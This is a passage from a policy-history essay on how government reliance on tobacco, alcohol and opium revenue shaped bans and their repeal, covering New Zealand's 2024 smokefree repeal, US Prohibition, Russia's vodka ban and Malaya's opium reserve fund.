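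Cabinet agreed to the repeal on 18 December. Parliament received the bill in the last week of February 2024 and passed it within days under urgency, a procedure that lets a government skip the usual public hearings. *Government implements its commitment to reverse regulation of smoked tobacco products* (Shrive and Sivananthan, 2024) describes the bill as part of the government's plan for its first 100 days. The government held no public consultation (Ministry of Health, *Smokefree Environments and Regulated Products Amendment Bill*, 2024). Bills in the 100-day plan were exempt from the usual impact statement. In the Ministry of Health's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2024), officials answered "no" when asked whether any analysis of the repeal's costs and benefits was available.

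### Other explanations for the repeal

The government said the law would expand the black market. This was a reasonable worry. In 2021 health ministry officials had expected illegal sales to grow, because smugglers could offer full-strength cigarettes that no legal shop could sell. Customs estimated that illegal tobacco made up 6 or 7 per cent of the market. In *Thank you for smoking*, Canty and Hefler say that tobacco control academics and advocates have "effectively debunked" the claim, which seems too strong given what the officials expected. In Australia, the Treasury recently cut its forecast of tobacco excise by A$8.2 billion over four years. *Budget takes $8.2b hit thanks to black market tobacco*, by Shteyman, connects the loss to illegal sales, although Australia's problem comes mostly from high taxes, not a nicotine limit.

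The black market is a better argument against the nicotine limit than against the generational ban, which would at first have affected few existing smokers. The government repealed both measures. David Seymour, ACT's leader, added a fiscal point to the black market argument, saying that corner shops would keep selling cigarettes and "the Government can continue to tax it".

Costello was also worried about crime. With only 600 shops left, each would hold more stock and might attract more robbers, and shopkeepers would have to turn away a growing group of adults. In 2021, officials had suggested that robberies might fall at the thousands of corner shops that stopped selling cigarettes, but they rated the evidence for this as unknown, and Costello didn't have much data either. Concern about robberies also doesn't explain why the government dropped the nicotine limit, since weaker cigarettes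 would presumably be less worth stealing.

Labour blamed the tobacco industry for the repeal, which its health spokesperson, Ayesha Verrall, called a "dirty deal done behind closed doors" in Scoop's *Smokefree Generation To Be Trashed For Tax Cuts*. Ait Ouakrim and colleagues estimated that the repeal would bring manufacturers, distributors and retailers an extra NZ$12.4 billion in revenue by 2040, nearly a third of it from Māori. This expected gain doesn't show that the industry caused the repeal. Costello told Cabinet that officials had confirmed the industry had no part in preparing her paper, although this doesn't rule out earlier contact between the industry and the political parties.

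The government's later decision on heated tobacco is better evidence of industry influence. In 2024 it halved the excise on these products, which warm tobacco without burning it. RNZ (2024) reported that Philip Morris had lobbied for such a cut. Cabinet set aside NZ$216 million to cover the lost revenue, according to the Ministry of Health's *Reducing the excise duty on heated tobacco products*. In *HTP Change Aimed At Stopping Smoking*, Costello replied to critics that the government would lose this money only if many people quit smoking, which would be good for their health. The decision could reflect lobbying or a sincere belief that heated tobacco is safer. Either way, a government seeking only to maximise tobacco revenue would not have risked the money.

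Some defenders of the repeal also have links to the industry. Filter's *New Zealand Splits Opinion by Scrapping Smoking Ban* quotes Marewa Glover, a Māori behavioural scientist who thinks prohibition would have exposed Māori to more violence and policing. Her research centre and Filter's publisher have received grants from the Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The article also quotes Eric Crampton, an economist who thinks the health benefits were always overstated. The recent fall in smoking gives his view some support.

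Coalition bargaining, made easier by the tobacco revenue, is the explanation for the repeal that best fits the record. Labour had passed the law while collecting about NZ$1.7 billion a year in tobacco excise, even though its officials had warned that receipts would fall sharply. When the next government repealed the law, the Treasury expected receipts to keep declining, so revenue dependence alone can't explain the change. National had also been less hostile to the law than its coalition partners. Shane Reti, who became health minister, had earlier supported the nicotine limit, and in RNZ's *Smokefree law changes a 'completely backwards step'* (2023) a leading campaigner said health professionals were shocked because they had counted on him.

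National could have found the money elsewhere. In the mini-budget of December 2023, Willis announced decisions worth about NZ$7.4 billion over four years. One of them, ending tax deductions for depreciation on commercial buildings, was worth NZ$2.3 billion (Coughlan, 2023, *Willis unveils $7.4b in cuts; Question Time chaos over Smokefree legislation*). But National had just lost a tax it was counting on, and its partners were demanding something that would raise about half as much, so it had little reason to resist them. National used tobacco revenue to help cut income tax, the reverse of what the United States had done when it used income tax to replace alcohol revenue.

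### Smoking stayed disreputable

The repeal doesn't seem to have made smoking respectable. Costello wrote that the government still wanted daily smoking below 5 per cent and disagreed with Labour only about the means. The government kept plain packaging and the bans on displaying cigarettes in shops and smoking in indoor workplaces. Even George Laking, a cancer doctor who favours vaping as a substitute for cigarettes, told Filter that some might call the government "addicted to tobacco tax money", an accusation that is embarrassing only where people already think badly of tobacco.

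Many smokers shared the disapproval. In a survey that officials cited in 2021, 77 per cent of current smokers supported a smokefree generation policy. Smokers who find it hard to quit may still want to stop their children from starting. The survey came before the repeal, so it can't show whether attitudes changed afterwards. Daily smoking had already fallen from 16.4 to 6.8 per cent of adults in about a decade.

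New Zealand's dependence on tobacco revenue helped to block a law, but it did not protect smoking from stigma. It may, however, have slowed the growth of that stigma. Officials had wanted fewer shops to sell tobacco, partly to signal that it "is not a normal consumer good", but thousands of ordinary shops still sell cigarettes.

### Britain's generational ban

The United Kingdom has adopted a generational sales ban, the part of New Zealand's law that would have cost the least at first. Its Conservative government proposed the ban in October 2023, the month before New Zealand's coalition promised to repeal its own. A Labour government later took up the plan, and the Tobacco and Vapes Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. According to Mondaq's *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 becomes law*, the sales ban should apply from 1 January 2027 to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, the same dates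 that New Zealand had chosen. The University of Bath's *Tobacco control researchers welcome the landmark Tobacco and Vapes Act* notes that the Maldives enacted a similar ban in 2025.

The British Treasury had much more tobacco revenue at stake than New Zealand's in absolute terms, though not as a share of its budget. But that revenue was already falling. James Murray's *Tobacco* (2025), a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that cigarette receipts fell from £7.57 billion in 2022/23 to £6.54 billion a year later. *Tobacco duties*, by the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, says expected receipts for 2027–28 were revised down by £2.7 billion, partly because smokers were switching to vapes. A finance minister has less reason to defend revenue that is falling without any new law.

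The ban will also take effect slowly. In 2027 it will affect only people turning 18, and by the end of 2031 the oldest people it covers will be 22. Most smokers can go on buying cigarettes and paying tax on them for decades. Britain did not copy New Zealand's nicotine limit, which would have reduced receipts within one term of office. It has taken powers to license tobacco shops, as ASH's *The Tobacco and Vapes Act* explains, but has not capped their number at 600 or any other level. The British case therefore shows that a government will give up tobacco revenue that its successors would have collected, but not that it would have accepted a large loss in its next budget.

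### American states and the tobacco settlement

Most American states get tobacco money from a legal settlement as well as from excise taxes. In 1998, 46 states settled lawsuits against the largest cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to continue paying after that. Each annual payment depends partly on how many cigarettes the companies ship, so the states would receive less if people smoked less.

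Many states then borrowed against that income by selling bonds to be repaid from future settlement payments. A state that starts with $100 million a year and expects cigarette sales to fall by 2 per cent annually would expect about $67 million in the twentieth year, ignoring inflation. If sales fall by 4 per cent a year instead, it would receive only about $44 million, and it may already have borrowed against the difference and spent the money.

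In many cases, the bond investors bear such a shortfall, which should reduce a state's interest in cigarette sales. But some states, including California and New York, backed some of their bonds with their own budgets to get better terms, and others had pledged only part of their settlement payments and still relied on the rest. Excise is more flexible than settlement payments because a government can raise the rate when sales fall or decide to manage without the money. A state can't change the settlement formula alone or take back payments it has pledged to bondholders.

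The settlement also gave states a reason to keep the companies solvent. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment, and attorneys general from many states asked the court to reduce the bond. Meanwhile, states kept raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in restaurants and bars, and the share of Americans who smoked continued to fall.

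## The United States: alcohol taxes, Prohibition and repeal

Before the First World War, the American federal government got about a third of its revenue from taxes on alcohol, several times the share that China now gets from tobacco. Congress voted to ban alcohol anyway in 1917, then voted to end the ban in 1933. One explanation for both decisions is that the income tax replaced alcohol taxes as a source of revenue, then brought in far less during the Depression.

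### A third of federal revenue

Abraham Lincoln's government brought back a tax on alcohol in 1861 to help pay for the Civil War, and later governments kept it. According to the Heinz History Center, the tax raised more than $200 million a year by 1910, second only to tariffs.

Many Americans condemned drinking throughout this period. The temperance movement began campaigning against alcohol in the 1820s. *The Debate over the Eighteenth Amendment* (Oxford University Press) reports that around 1900 more Americans belonged to groups such as the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Anti-Saloon League than to any other public interest groups. So the government's dependence on liquor taxes did not stop a large part of the public from finding the liquor trade disgraceful.

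Dependence on alcohol taxes did more to protect the trade from federal law than from state law. From 1876, members of Congress proposed a prohibition amendment to the Constitution in nearly every session, but none got out of committee until 1914. States were much more willing to act. By 1916, according to American Heritage, 23 of them had some form of dry law, meaning a ban on alcohol across the state or in districts that voted for one. A state that went dry lost its own licence fees, but most of the lost tax revenue would have gone to the federal government.

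The industry may have relied too much on this protection. Many brewers and distillers did not take the early campaigns seriously, because they couldn't imagine the government giving up so much money.

### Boudreaux and Pritchard's argument

*The Price of Prohibition* (Boudreaux and Pritchard, 1994) starts from public-choice theory, which uses economics to explain politics and assumes that politicians mostly pursue their own interests. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, and they can win votes by spending public money on influential groups or by passing laws that a well-organized movement wants on moral grounds. A vote for national prohibition would have pleased the temperance movement but cost Congress a third of the money it had to spend. Boudreaux and Pritchard think this is why Congress resisted the movement for so long.

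The income tax reduced that cost. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, let Congress tax incomes nationally. The tax brought in little until the United States entered the war in 1917. Boudreaux and Pritchard compare its yield, including taxes on company profits, with the two older sources:

| Year | Income tax ($ million) | Customs and liquor taxes ($ million) | Income tax as a share of the total |
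|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 35 | 549 | 6% |
| 1914 | 71 | 519 | 12% |
| 1916 | 125 | 461 | 21% |
| 1917 | 360 | 510 | 41% |
| 1918 | 2,314 | 624 | 79% |
| 1920 | 3,945 | 463 | 90% |

The increase between 1917 and 1918 was about three times the total yield of customs and liquor taxes. Congress sent the Prohibition amendment to the states in December 1917, so the argument works only if members already expected this money, and they did. In October they had passed a War Revenue Act that they thought would raise $2.5 billion a year, so the government's net fiscal stake in liquor had shrunk to almost nothing. The act raised more than $2.3 billion in 1918.

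Boudreaux and Pritchard also explain repeal by the government's need for revenue. Between 1930 and 1933, income tax receipts fell by 60 per cent and total federal receipts by 37 per cent, after adjusting for changes in prices, even though Congress more than tripled the lowest rate of income tax in 1932. Jouett Shouse, who led the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, predicted that legal alcohol would raise at least $1 billion in revenue. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by December. Liquor taxes rose from 2 per cent of federal revenue in 1933 to 13 per cent in 1936.

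Boudreaux and Pritchard rely mostly on timing. They compare annual receipts with votes in Congress and show that each change of policy followed a change in revenue. They run no regression, and one on national data would not have told them much, with only one ban and one repeal to study. But the country also went to war in 1917, and by 1933 about three years of depression had changed what voters wanted from the government, so timing alone can't separate the effect of tax receipts from the effects of war and depression.

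### The Anti-Saloon League and the income tax

The campaigners' behaviour is better evidence that revenue mattered. The Anti-Saloon League, which Wayne Wheeler made the most effective pressure group in the country, campaigned only to end the alcohol trade. Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, an extract from Daniel Okrent's history of Prohibition, quotes a statement the League's executive committee made in April 1913, two months after the states ratified the income tax amendment. The committee wrote that the main objection to national prohibition had been that "the government must have the revenue". With the amendment ratified, it announced a constitutional ban as its new goal.

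The League had also worked with Western populists to get the income tax amendment ratified, which helped create a replacement for liquor revenue before the League asked Congress to give that revenue up. The American Prohibition Museum's *Liquor and Taxation* describes an explicit bargain in which income tax supporters agreed to back Prohibition in return. It gives no source, and the two sides may not have needed a bargain, since many people wanted both reforms. William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, publicly supported both. A Future of Capitalism review of Okrent's book quotes his observation that eight of the first nine states to ratify the income tax were in the South or on its border, where many prohibitionists saw the tax as a way to strike back at the North.

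The League joined a campaign for an income tax that others had started. Democrats had passed one in 1894 so that they could lower tariffs, but the Supreme Court struck it down a year later. Its supporters then sought a constitutional amendment, mainly because they disliked tariffs and great fortunes. The League recognised that an income tax could replace the revenue from alcohol taxes, and it supported their campaign. The 1913 tax took 1 per cent of personal income above $3,000, and the League was lucky that a war multiplied the yield sooner than anyone could have foreseen.

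Besides revenue, the League was optimistic that year because Congress had just overridden a presidential veto of a bill to stop shipments of alcohol into dry states. The House vote was 246 to 95.

### Other explanations for the ban

In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a prohibition amendment, well short of the two-thirds it needed. The vote is still a difficulty for Boudreaux and Pritchard's argument, because the income tax had raised only $71 million that year, and about half the members who voted were willing to give up the liquor taxes before anything had replaced them. Some may have voted for the amendment because they expected it to fail. Others may have reasoned that they could raise the income tax later if necessary.

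They may also have been afraid of the League. Wheeler found close races and delivered a bloc of voters who cared more about alcohol than about party. A candidate with 45 per cent support could win with the League's voters, even in a district where most people would have voted against prohibition in a referendum. In Ohio the League opposed 70 sitting legislators and defeated all of them. In 1905 it unseated a popular Republican governor who had insisted on changes to one of its bills, while every other Republican on the statewide ticket won.

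Wheeler wrote a decade later that the League knew on election night in 1916 that the new Congress would pass the amendment. Election night was five months before the country entered the war and almost a year before the War Revenue Act. Wheeler had reason to exaggerate his foresight, but the 1914 vote makes his claim believable.

The war helped the League in ways unrelated to taxes. Supporters of the ban said the country should use its grain to feed soldiers. A New York congressman recalled that argument in 1933 and pointed out that the grain elevators were full. Many brewers also had German names, and a dry politician from Wisconsin called Pabst, Schlitz, Blatz and Miller "the worst of all our German enemies". Wheeler secretly got the Senate to investigate the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that had fought prohibition largely with brewers' money.

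That investigation can't explain the vote in Congress, because the hearings opened nine months later, in September 1918. It may help to explain why 36 states ratified the amendment in only 394 days. In all, 46 of the 48 states ratified it. Federal revenue doesn't explain this speed very well, because state legislatures were giving up their own liquor taxes and licence fees, which the federal income tax did not replace. *The Great Depression Tax Revolts Revisited* (2001) reports that cities had to rely on property taxes instead, and that these made up over 90 per cent of the taxes levied by cities of more than 30,000 people throughout the 1920s.

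The income tax therefore seems to have made national prohibition possible more than it caused it. It removed an objection that had helped keep the amendment in committee for decades. The pressure came from the League's voters, and the war made it much harder for the brewers to defend themselves.

### Other explanations for repeal

Prohibition reduced drinking without ending it. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* cites an estimate that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level and then climbed to 60 or 70 per cent. New York's police commissioner once estimated that the city had 32,000 illegal bars. Criminal syndicates ran much of the trade, and governments spent little on stopping them. In 1926 all the state legislatures together spent $698,855 on enforcement, about an eighth of what they spent enforcing fish and game laws. Okrent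 thinks that crime, contempt for the law and exhaustion had turned much of the country against Prohibition by the late 1920s, before the Depression began.

Boudreaux and Pritchard reply that unpopular laws often survive. In 1994 several states still had unenforced laws against adultery, and no one had organized to repeal them. If Prohibition annoyed voters, Congress could have stopped funding enforcement, but it could hardly have taxed a product that the Constitution banned. Adultery is a poor comparison because it doesn't fund organized crime. Without enforcement people could have drunk freely, but criminal syndicates would still have been selling the alcohol. Boudreaux and Pritchard are more convincing when they note, following the historian Norman Clark, that few people called for outright repeal before 1930.

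In their paper, they say that taxes were not the only force behind repeal and that a change in opinion also helped. Boudreaux dropped this caution in *Taxes, Prohibition, and Politics* (Cafe Hayek, 2006), writing that repeal had "next to nothing to do with prohibition's ineffectiveness". His own evidence doesn't support the stronger claim. The strongest evidence in the paper is a 1934 statement by a leader of the repeal campaign in the House, who said that without the revenue argument "we would not have had repeal for at least ten years". This suggests that revenue brought repeal forward, perhaps by a decade, and that he expected repeal to happen eventually for other reasons.

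The Democratic platform of 1932 is weaker evidence than Boudreaux and Pritchard suggest. They quote it as calling for repeal to provide "a proper and needed revenue". *The politics of beer* (Poelmans, Dove and Taylor, 2017) reproduces the full sentence, which is about legalizing beer and other drinks weak enough to be constitutional before repeal. Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to do this nine days after taking office in March 1933, and he signed the bill eight or nine days later. By then a legal alcohol industry offered the government economic growth as well as revenue. In the House debate, members talked a great deal about jobs. One said the breweries of New England would soon employ 15,000 workers, and others promised farmers a market for their barley.

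Poelmans and her co-authors analysed the votes on the beer bill statistically and found that party loyalty and special interests, such as brewing and the growing of barley and hops, were particularly important. The need for revenue may still explain why the leadership brought the bill forward. It can't explain why members voted differently, since they all faced the same federal shortfall.

Some wealthy opponents of Prohibition, including the industrialists Pierre and Irénée du Pont, supported repeal in the hope that liquor taxes would replace the income tax, the reverse of the League's plan. A Georgia congressman accused supporters of the beer bill of trying to "save themselves from taxes at the expense of the poor". From 1934 effective income tax rates fell for people with net incomes of $20,000 or less, but not for the richest, so the du Ponts did not get what they wanted.

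*The Great Depression Tax Revolts Revisited*, published in a libertarian journal, extends the fiscal explanation to states and cities. Total taxes rose from 11.6 to 21.1 per cent of national income between 1929 and 1932, mostly because incomes collapsed, and thousands of local groups protested against property taxes. The article argues that politicians supported repeal so that alcohol taxes could provide some of the revenue governments needed. By 1938, states were collecting more than $250 million a year from these taxes. But the article acknowledges that the protest groups avoided taking a position on alcohol for fear of dividing their members, so it has little direct evidence that they caused repeal.

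Estimates of what Prohibition cost the treasury vary widely. In 1932 the economist Clark Warburton put the federal loss by 1931 at between $326 million and $1.7 billion. The American Prohibition Museum gives $11 billion for the whole period. That is nearly $800 million a year, more than customs and liquor taxes together produced in any year Boudreaux and Pritchard list, so it is probably too high. Repeal yielded less than its supporters had promised. Federal alcohol taxes brought in $259 million in 1934, about a quarter of what Shouse had predicted.

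The shortfall in revenue still seems the best explanation for why repeal came as early as 1933, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the demand for jobs, which also came from the Depression. The shortfall explains much less about why the public had tired of Prohibition. The government's renewed need for liquor taxes also did not make alcohol fully respectable again. Opponents of the beer bill complained mainly that it would bring back the saloon, and after repeal the states restricted drinking with age limits and closing hours. Five states still banned beer at the beginning of 1934.

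### Russia's vodka ban

Russia banned vodka in 1914 with nothing ready to replace the revenue. According to Marks's *War Finance (Russian Empire)* (2014), the state vodka monopoly supplied 28 per cent of the budget, more than any other source. The Spectator reported in October 1914 that critics of Russia had long predicted the tsar would never risk so much money. But Nicholas II believed that drunkenness had contributed to Russia's defeat by Japan and to the revolution of 1905. He controlled the monopoly and did not need the approval of two-thirds of a parliament. He stopped vodka sales during mobilization in August and then for the rest of the war. In September, according to Time, he told an uncle by telegram that he had decided to end the government's sale of vodka forever.

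Andrei Shingarev, a liberal member of the Russian parliament, complained that no country had ever given up its main source of revenue during a war. The budget deficit was 40 per cent in 1914, 76 per cent in 1915 and 78 per cent in 1916. Most of the deficit came from the cost of the war. If the figures are shares of spending, restoring the lost vodka revenue would have cut the 1915 deficit only to about 67 per cent. But the government had few other ways to fill the gap. Its income tax did not start until January 1917, two months before the monarchy fell, so it borrowed abroad and printed money. The State Bank printed 4 or 5 million rubles a day before the war and 50 million a day by early 1917. The resulting inflation, which food price controls and German conquests made worse, helped cause the riots that brought down the tsar.

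The Soviet government inherited the ban and the shortage of money. According to Sunday Magazine's *Vodka or Ruin*, it relaxed the ban in stages, allowing wine in 1921, beer in 1922, stronger drinks from 1923, and vodka of up to 40 per cent alcohol in August 1925.

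## Colonial Southeast Asia: how governments gave up opium revenue

In the early 1920s the Straits Settlements, a British colony made up of Singapore, Penang and Melaka, got about half its revenue from selling opium to smokers. That is a larger share than the United States got from alcohol before Prohibition, and far larger than China gets from tobacco today. Other British, French and Dutch colonies in the region sold opium too. Between the 1890s and the 1940s they all restricted the drug, and eventually they gave up the revenue. Opium lost its respectability even though these governments depended on it, so a government's dependence on a product does not make stigma impossible.

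In *Empires of Vice* (2020), the political scientist Diana Kim notes that a British politician could boast in 1875 that opium let the empire "serve God and Mammon at the same time". Within about fifty years, no imperial government would openly admit to taxing opium for profit. Kim tries to explain this reversal.

### How much the colonies relied on opium

For most of the nineteenth century, colonial governments sold private merchants, most of them Chinese, the right to import opium and sell it locally. Under this system, called tax farming, a government collected a fee without running any shops. From 1894, government monopolies gradually took over importing, preparing and selling the drug. By the 1920s, every European colony in the region and independent Thailand had such a monopoly.

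Kim's work and British official papers give these shares of revenue:

| Colony | Period | Opium's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Straits Settlements | 19th-century peak | over 50% |
| Cochinchina (southern Vietnam) | 19th century | about 50% |
| Burma, Borneo, Cambodia, Laos, Java, the Philippines | peak years | 10–35% |
| Straits Settlements | early 1920s | 40–55% |
| Johore | late 1920s | 27% |
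| Federated Malay States | late 1920s | 13% |
| Straits Settlements | 1930 | 23% (after costs) |

These figures are rough. Kim warns in an interview (Collins, 2020, *Diana Kim on the Opium Industry in Colonial Southeast Asia*) that officials kept changing how they calculated revenue and costs. In French Indochina they inflated the numbers to make the colony look solvent to investors. But even on a cautious reading, the Straits Settlements were extremely dependent on opium. Hansard (1925), the record of the British Parliament, records the colony's net opium revenue in 1922 as 14.7 million Straits dollars, or nearly $17 per inhabitant, compared with less than $4 from alcohol.

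### Officials who turned against their own trade

Margaret Levi's theory of revenue-seeking rulers doesn't predict that a colony would abandon its best tax. In Broadstreet's *Opium, Empire, and the Symbolic Capacity of Bureaucratic States*, Kim argues that the junior and middle-ranking officials who managed opium gradually lost confidence in it. Their predecessors had started taxing opium smoking as a vice of Asian subjects, without working out what made it a vice or why the state should be involved. Later officials had to count the smokers, sort them into categories and explain the results to their superiors. Through this routine work they came to describe opium as a danger to public order or to the colony's finances. Their reports built on earlier reports until senior officials took the danger for granted and used it to justify new restrictions, though few of the junior officials had set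 out to end the trade.

In Kim's account, colonial officials recorded opium's harms because they had to run the industry, even though dependence on an industry usually gives officials a reason to keep quiet about its harms.

Burma was the first Southeast Asian colony where Europeans banned popular opium consumption. Its Excise Department originally counted consumers on forms borrowed from Bengal, which sorted people by religion. Most people in Burma were Buddhists, so nearly all consumers ended up under "other". Officials changed the headings to "Burman" and "non-Burman" but never specified who counted as a Burman. Over about twenty years they built a picture of "morally wrecked" Burmans who were causing social disorder. In 1894 the government introduced the ban and set up the region's first opium monopoly.

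The Burmese government had less to lose than Singapore's, and it kept some of its opium revenue, as it still had an opium shop in Rangoon in the 1920s. It may also have wanted control of the trade for its own sake. In a review of *Empires of Vice*, Virginia Berridge points out that the monopoly let the government replace the wealthy Chinese merchants who had run the tax farms.

### The Malayan reserve fund

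Officials in Singapore came to describe the budget's dependence on opium as the problem, but they were slow to study it. In 1903 the governor admitted that no official or department had ever examined the opium farms' finances. A commission took evidence in 1907 and 1908, and Kim's *The Sticky Problem of Opium Revenue* lists the replacements officials considered, including higher taxes on alcohol, tobacco and kerosene, an estate tax and a state monopoly of pawnbroking. None would have raised enough. A poll tax on Chinese migrants would have needed to be $10 or $15 a head. A spokesman for Singapore's businesses said an income tax was "fifty if not one hundred years in advance of the times", although the United States would soon use one to replace its liquor revenue.

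In 1912 Britain signed the Hague Opium Convention, which committed it to the "gradual and effective suppression" of opium smoking. By the end of 1924 the Straits Settlements had collected another $149.9 million from opium, before costs. The colony had tried to discourage smoking by raising the price, which also increased the share of its revenue that came from opium. By 1925 the British government thought that further price increases would only help smugglers. It hoped to register smokers and ration their opium instead, as a committee in Malaya had recommended to the Colonial Office (1924).

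*Correspondence relating to opium*, a set of letters in the National Archives from the Colonial Office, the London ministry that supervised the colonies, records how foreign criticism led to a plan for replacing opium revenue. At a conference in Geneva in November 1924, a Chinese delegate raised the subject of this revenue, and the British delegate replied that money would not deter his government from suppressing the drug. An American delegate, Bishop Brent, called such assurances "empty" while governments kept the money. During a break in the negotiations, ministers in London decided to promise an end to opium smoking in the Far Eastern colonies within 15 years. They did not consult the colonies, according to the Colonial Office's memorandum of October 1926.

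The promise had no fixed deadline, because the 15 years would begin only once a League of Nations commission decided that China and other producers had brought smuggling under control. In March 1925 the Colonial Office wrote to the governor in Singapore that Malaya's governments should stop depending on opium revenue in about 20 years. It admitted in the same letter that the 15 years were unlikely to start soon.

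In response, Arthur Meek Pountney, the colony's financial adviser, designed the Opium Revenue Replacement Reserve Fund. He had compiled detailed tables on Chinese migrants and opium in 1908. The legislative council set aside $30 million in August 1925 and agreed in October to add a tenth of the colony's revenue every year. The colony also raised duties on alcohol, tobacco and petroleum.

Pountney assumed that the fund would earn 4 per cent a year and the colony would reinvest the interest. In five years, $30 million would grow to $36.5 million, which would earn $1.46 million a year. If the colony also contributed about $2.7 million a year, a tenth of its expected revenue, the fund would reach about $51 million after five years and earn $2.05 million a year. After 20 years it would hold nearly $150 million and earn $5.9 million a year. The Colonial Office (1926) described this as rather more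 than half of what opium was then bringing in, so new taxes would have to supply the rest.

Other Malay states started similar funds. Brunei had an easier solution, since it hoped oil rent and royalties would more than replace its opium revenue after 1927.

Many taxpayers in the Straits Settlements resented paying for the benefit of later generations. In 1927 all the council members who did not work for the government opposed any contribution to the fund for 1928, and the colony made none. A new committee recommended abolishing the fund, but it told the Colonial Office that it could not usefully say which taxes should replace opium revenue.

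Leo Amery, the colonial secretary, refused to abolish the fund but let the colony stop contributing. He estimated the fund at $42.7 million, more than three years' opium revenue, and expected this to be enough while the colony introduced new taxes (Colonial Office, 1928). Amery also pointed out that people who stopped buying opium would spend their money on other things, which the colony could tax, so he thought the net loss would be much smaller than the opium revenue.

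By January 1931 the fund was worth more than six times the annual net revenue from opium. This ratio had roughly doubled, mainly because the revenue had fallen from $12.3 million in 1928 to $7.4 million in 1930. A League of Nations commission now urged governments to make their budgets independent of opium. Although officials had spent six years preparing to do without the money, the colony's treasurer objected in a memorandum to the Colonial Office that the colony would immediately lose about a quarter of its revenue. He added that health and education cost $7.2 million a year, equal to nearly all the opium revenue.

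The fund also didn't make people smoke less in its early years. The Colonial Office's figures for Malaya rose from 2.8 million taels of opium in 1924 to 3.6 million in 1927 (a tael is a little over an ounce). The Chinese population was growing, and consumption per head stayed roughly the same.

During the Depression, the colony began to use the fund for ordinary spending. In 1933 the Colonial Office allowed it to put the fund's interest into its general budget for three years (Colonial Office 1933). The fund had also invested in colonial government securities from Nigeria to Hong Kong, so money from Singapore's opium smokers helped finance other parts of the empire. In 1952, when the fund held $55 million, a doctor on the legislative council asked the government to spend some of it on treating addicts. The government refused, and by 1959 it had absorbed the money into its general surplus.

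### French Indochina

Officials in French Indochina were more worried about supply. They relied on imported opium and bought too much because they overestimated how well it would sell. To pay for it, they took money from an emergency account, planning to balance the books the following year. They were still overdrawing their accounts ten years later, when the monopoly went bankrupt and needed a bailout.

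The French opium monopoly in Indochina had more opium than it could sell, and officials concealed the problem by reporting fictitious sales. In *An Interview with Diana Kim about Empires of Vice*, Kim describes tons of opium rotting in the basement of the Bank of Indochina in Hanoi by the 1930s. Anyone who looked only at the falling revenue might have wrongly concluded that France was giving up opium on principle.

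Indochina is therefore weak evidence that a government will sacrifice revenue for moral reasons. The monopoly lasted until the late 1940s, and debt helped keep it going. This dependence is hard to see in a revenue table, because a government that has borrowed to buy stock needs to keep selling even when the trade earns very little.

### Missionaries, diplomats and the League of Nations

Historians have usually attributed the end of legal opium to pressure from outside the colonies. British campaigners founded the Society for the Suppression of the Opium Trade in 1874. American missionaries campaigned against the trade in China, and the United States took up the cause after it conquered the Philippines. Doctors in Western countries grew more worried about the drug. An international conference in Shanghai in 1909 led to the Hague convention, and after the First World War the League of Nations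 took over the system of control.

Burma's ban is hard to explain this way, because it came 15 years before the Shanghai conference and before the United States had any colony in the region. But campaigners had been active for two decades by then, and Kim reports that some colonial administrators had close connections to the anti-opium society. Administrators may therefore have brought the campaigners' moral views into the official reports they wrote.

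The Malayan fund fits the older explanation better. According to the Colonial Office's papers, the colony created the fund "practically at the direction of His Majesty's Government", partly to answer criticism in the United States. The governor thought the opium policy "unnecessary and likely to cause trouble" locally. In 1928, Amery wrote confidentially to the governor that the British government had faced embarrassment "at Geneva and in America" and that the policy was "not locally popular".

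Kim accepts that the pressure mattered, but replies that embarrassed diplomats had no practical way to replace half a colony's budget, and that it took someone like Pountney, who knew its finances in detail, to devise one. This explains the form the plan took, but not why London wanted a plan in 1925, after officials in Singapore had known about their dependence for decades.

Baker (2021), reviewing Kim's *Empires of Vice*, credits local administrators with hastening the end of the colonial opium regimes. Berridge accepts that they mattered but treats Kim's account as an addition to the older history. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, presents it as a challenge to the view that doctors or moral crusaders brought about prohibition. The Malayan papers support Berridge's more modest reading. Berridge and Kim both stress that what officials called prohibition was tight state regulation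 of a legal drug.

### War and the end of empire

Opium revenue became disreputable long before governments stopped collecting it. By 1924 it embarrassed British diplomats, though it still supplied nearly half of the Straits Settlements' budget. Dependence on the revenue helped delay action but did not prevent stigma. Opium was still legally sold in Singapore when the Japanese invaded nearly two decades later, and sales continued after the invasion.

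In 1943 the European powers declared that they would abolish their opium monopolies after the war. Japan was occupying Singapore at the time, so Britain was promising to give up revenue it wasn't collecting there. When the Europeans returned in 1945, they temporarily revived the monopolies, as did some independence movements. They said they needed foreign currency and feared unrest among poppy growers. The monopolies closed by the end of the decade, as colonial rule was beginning to end. Because of the war, it is impossible to know whether the Straits Settlements would have closed its opium shops voluntarily once its fund was large enough.

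The colonial governments also answered to London and Paris more than to the people they taxed. Amery could keep the fund against the advice of a local committee, and most opium smokers were Chinese migrants with little political influence. British ministers received the foreign criticism, while taxpayers in Singapore would pay most of the cost of responding to it. Britain did have some money at stake. In 1914 the Straits Settlements contributed more to imperial military funds than any other Crown Colony, and more than half of that contribution came from opium. But although the colony's officials had been struggling to devise new taxes since 1907, they did not have to persuade voters to accept them, as an elected government would have.

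After the war, governments turned sharply against opium smokers. A 1951 law made consuming opium in Singapore punishable by imprisonment, and in the 1970s nearly every country in the region introduced the death penalty for drug offences.

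## Oil and gas: exporters' budgets and importers' energy security

Iraq's government gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil, a far larger share than the Straits Settlements got from opium. Campaigners against fossil fuels face this dependence in exporting countries, and in importing countries they face a barrier that opium's opponents never did, because governments there need oil and gas for power stations, lorries and armies. In 2026 war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the channel between Iran and Oman that had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and many importing governments came to see their need for oil as a weakness.

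### The rentier state

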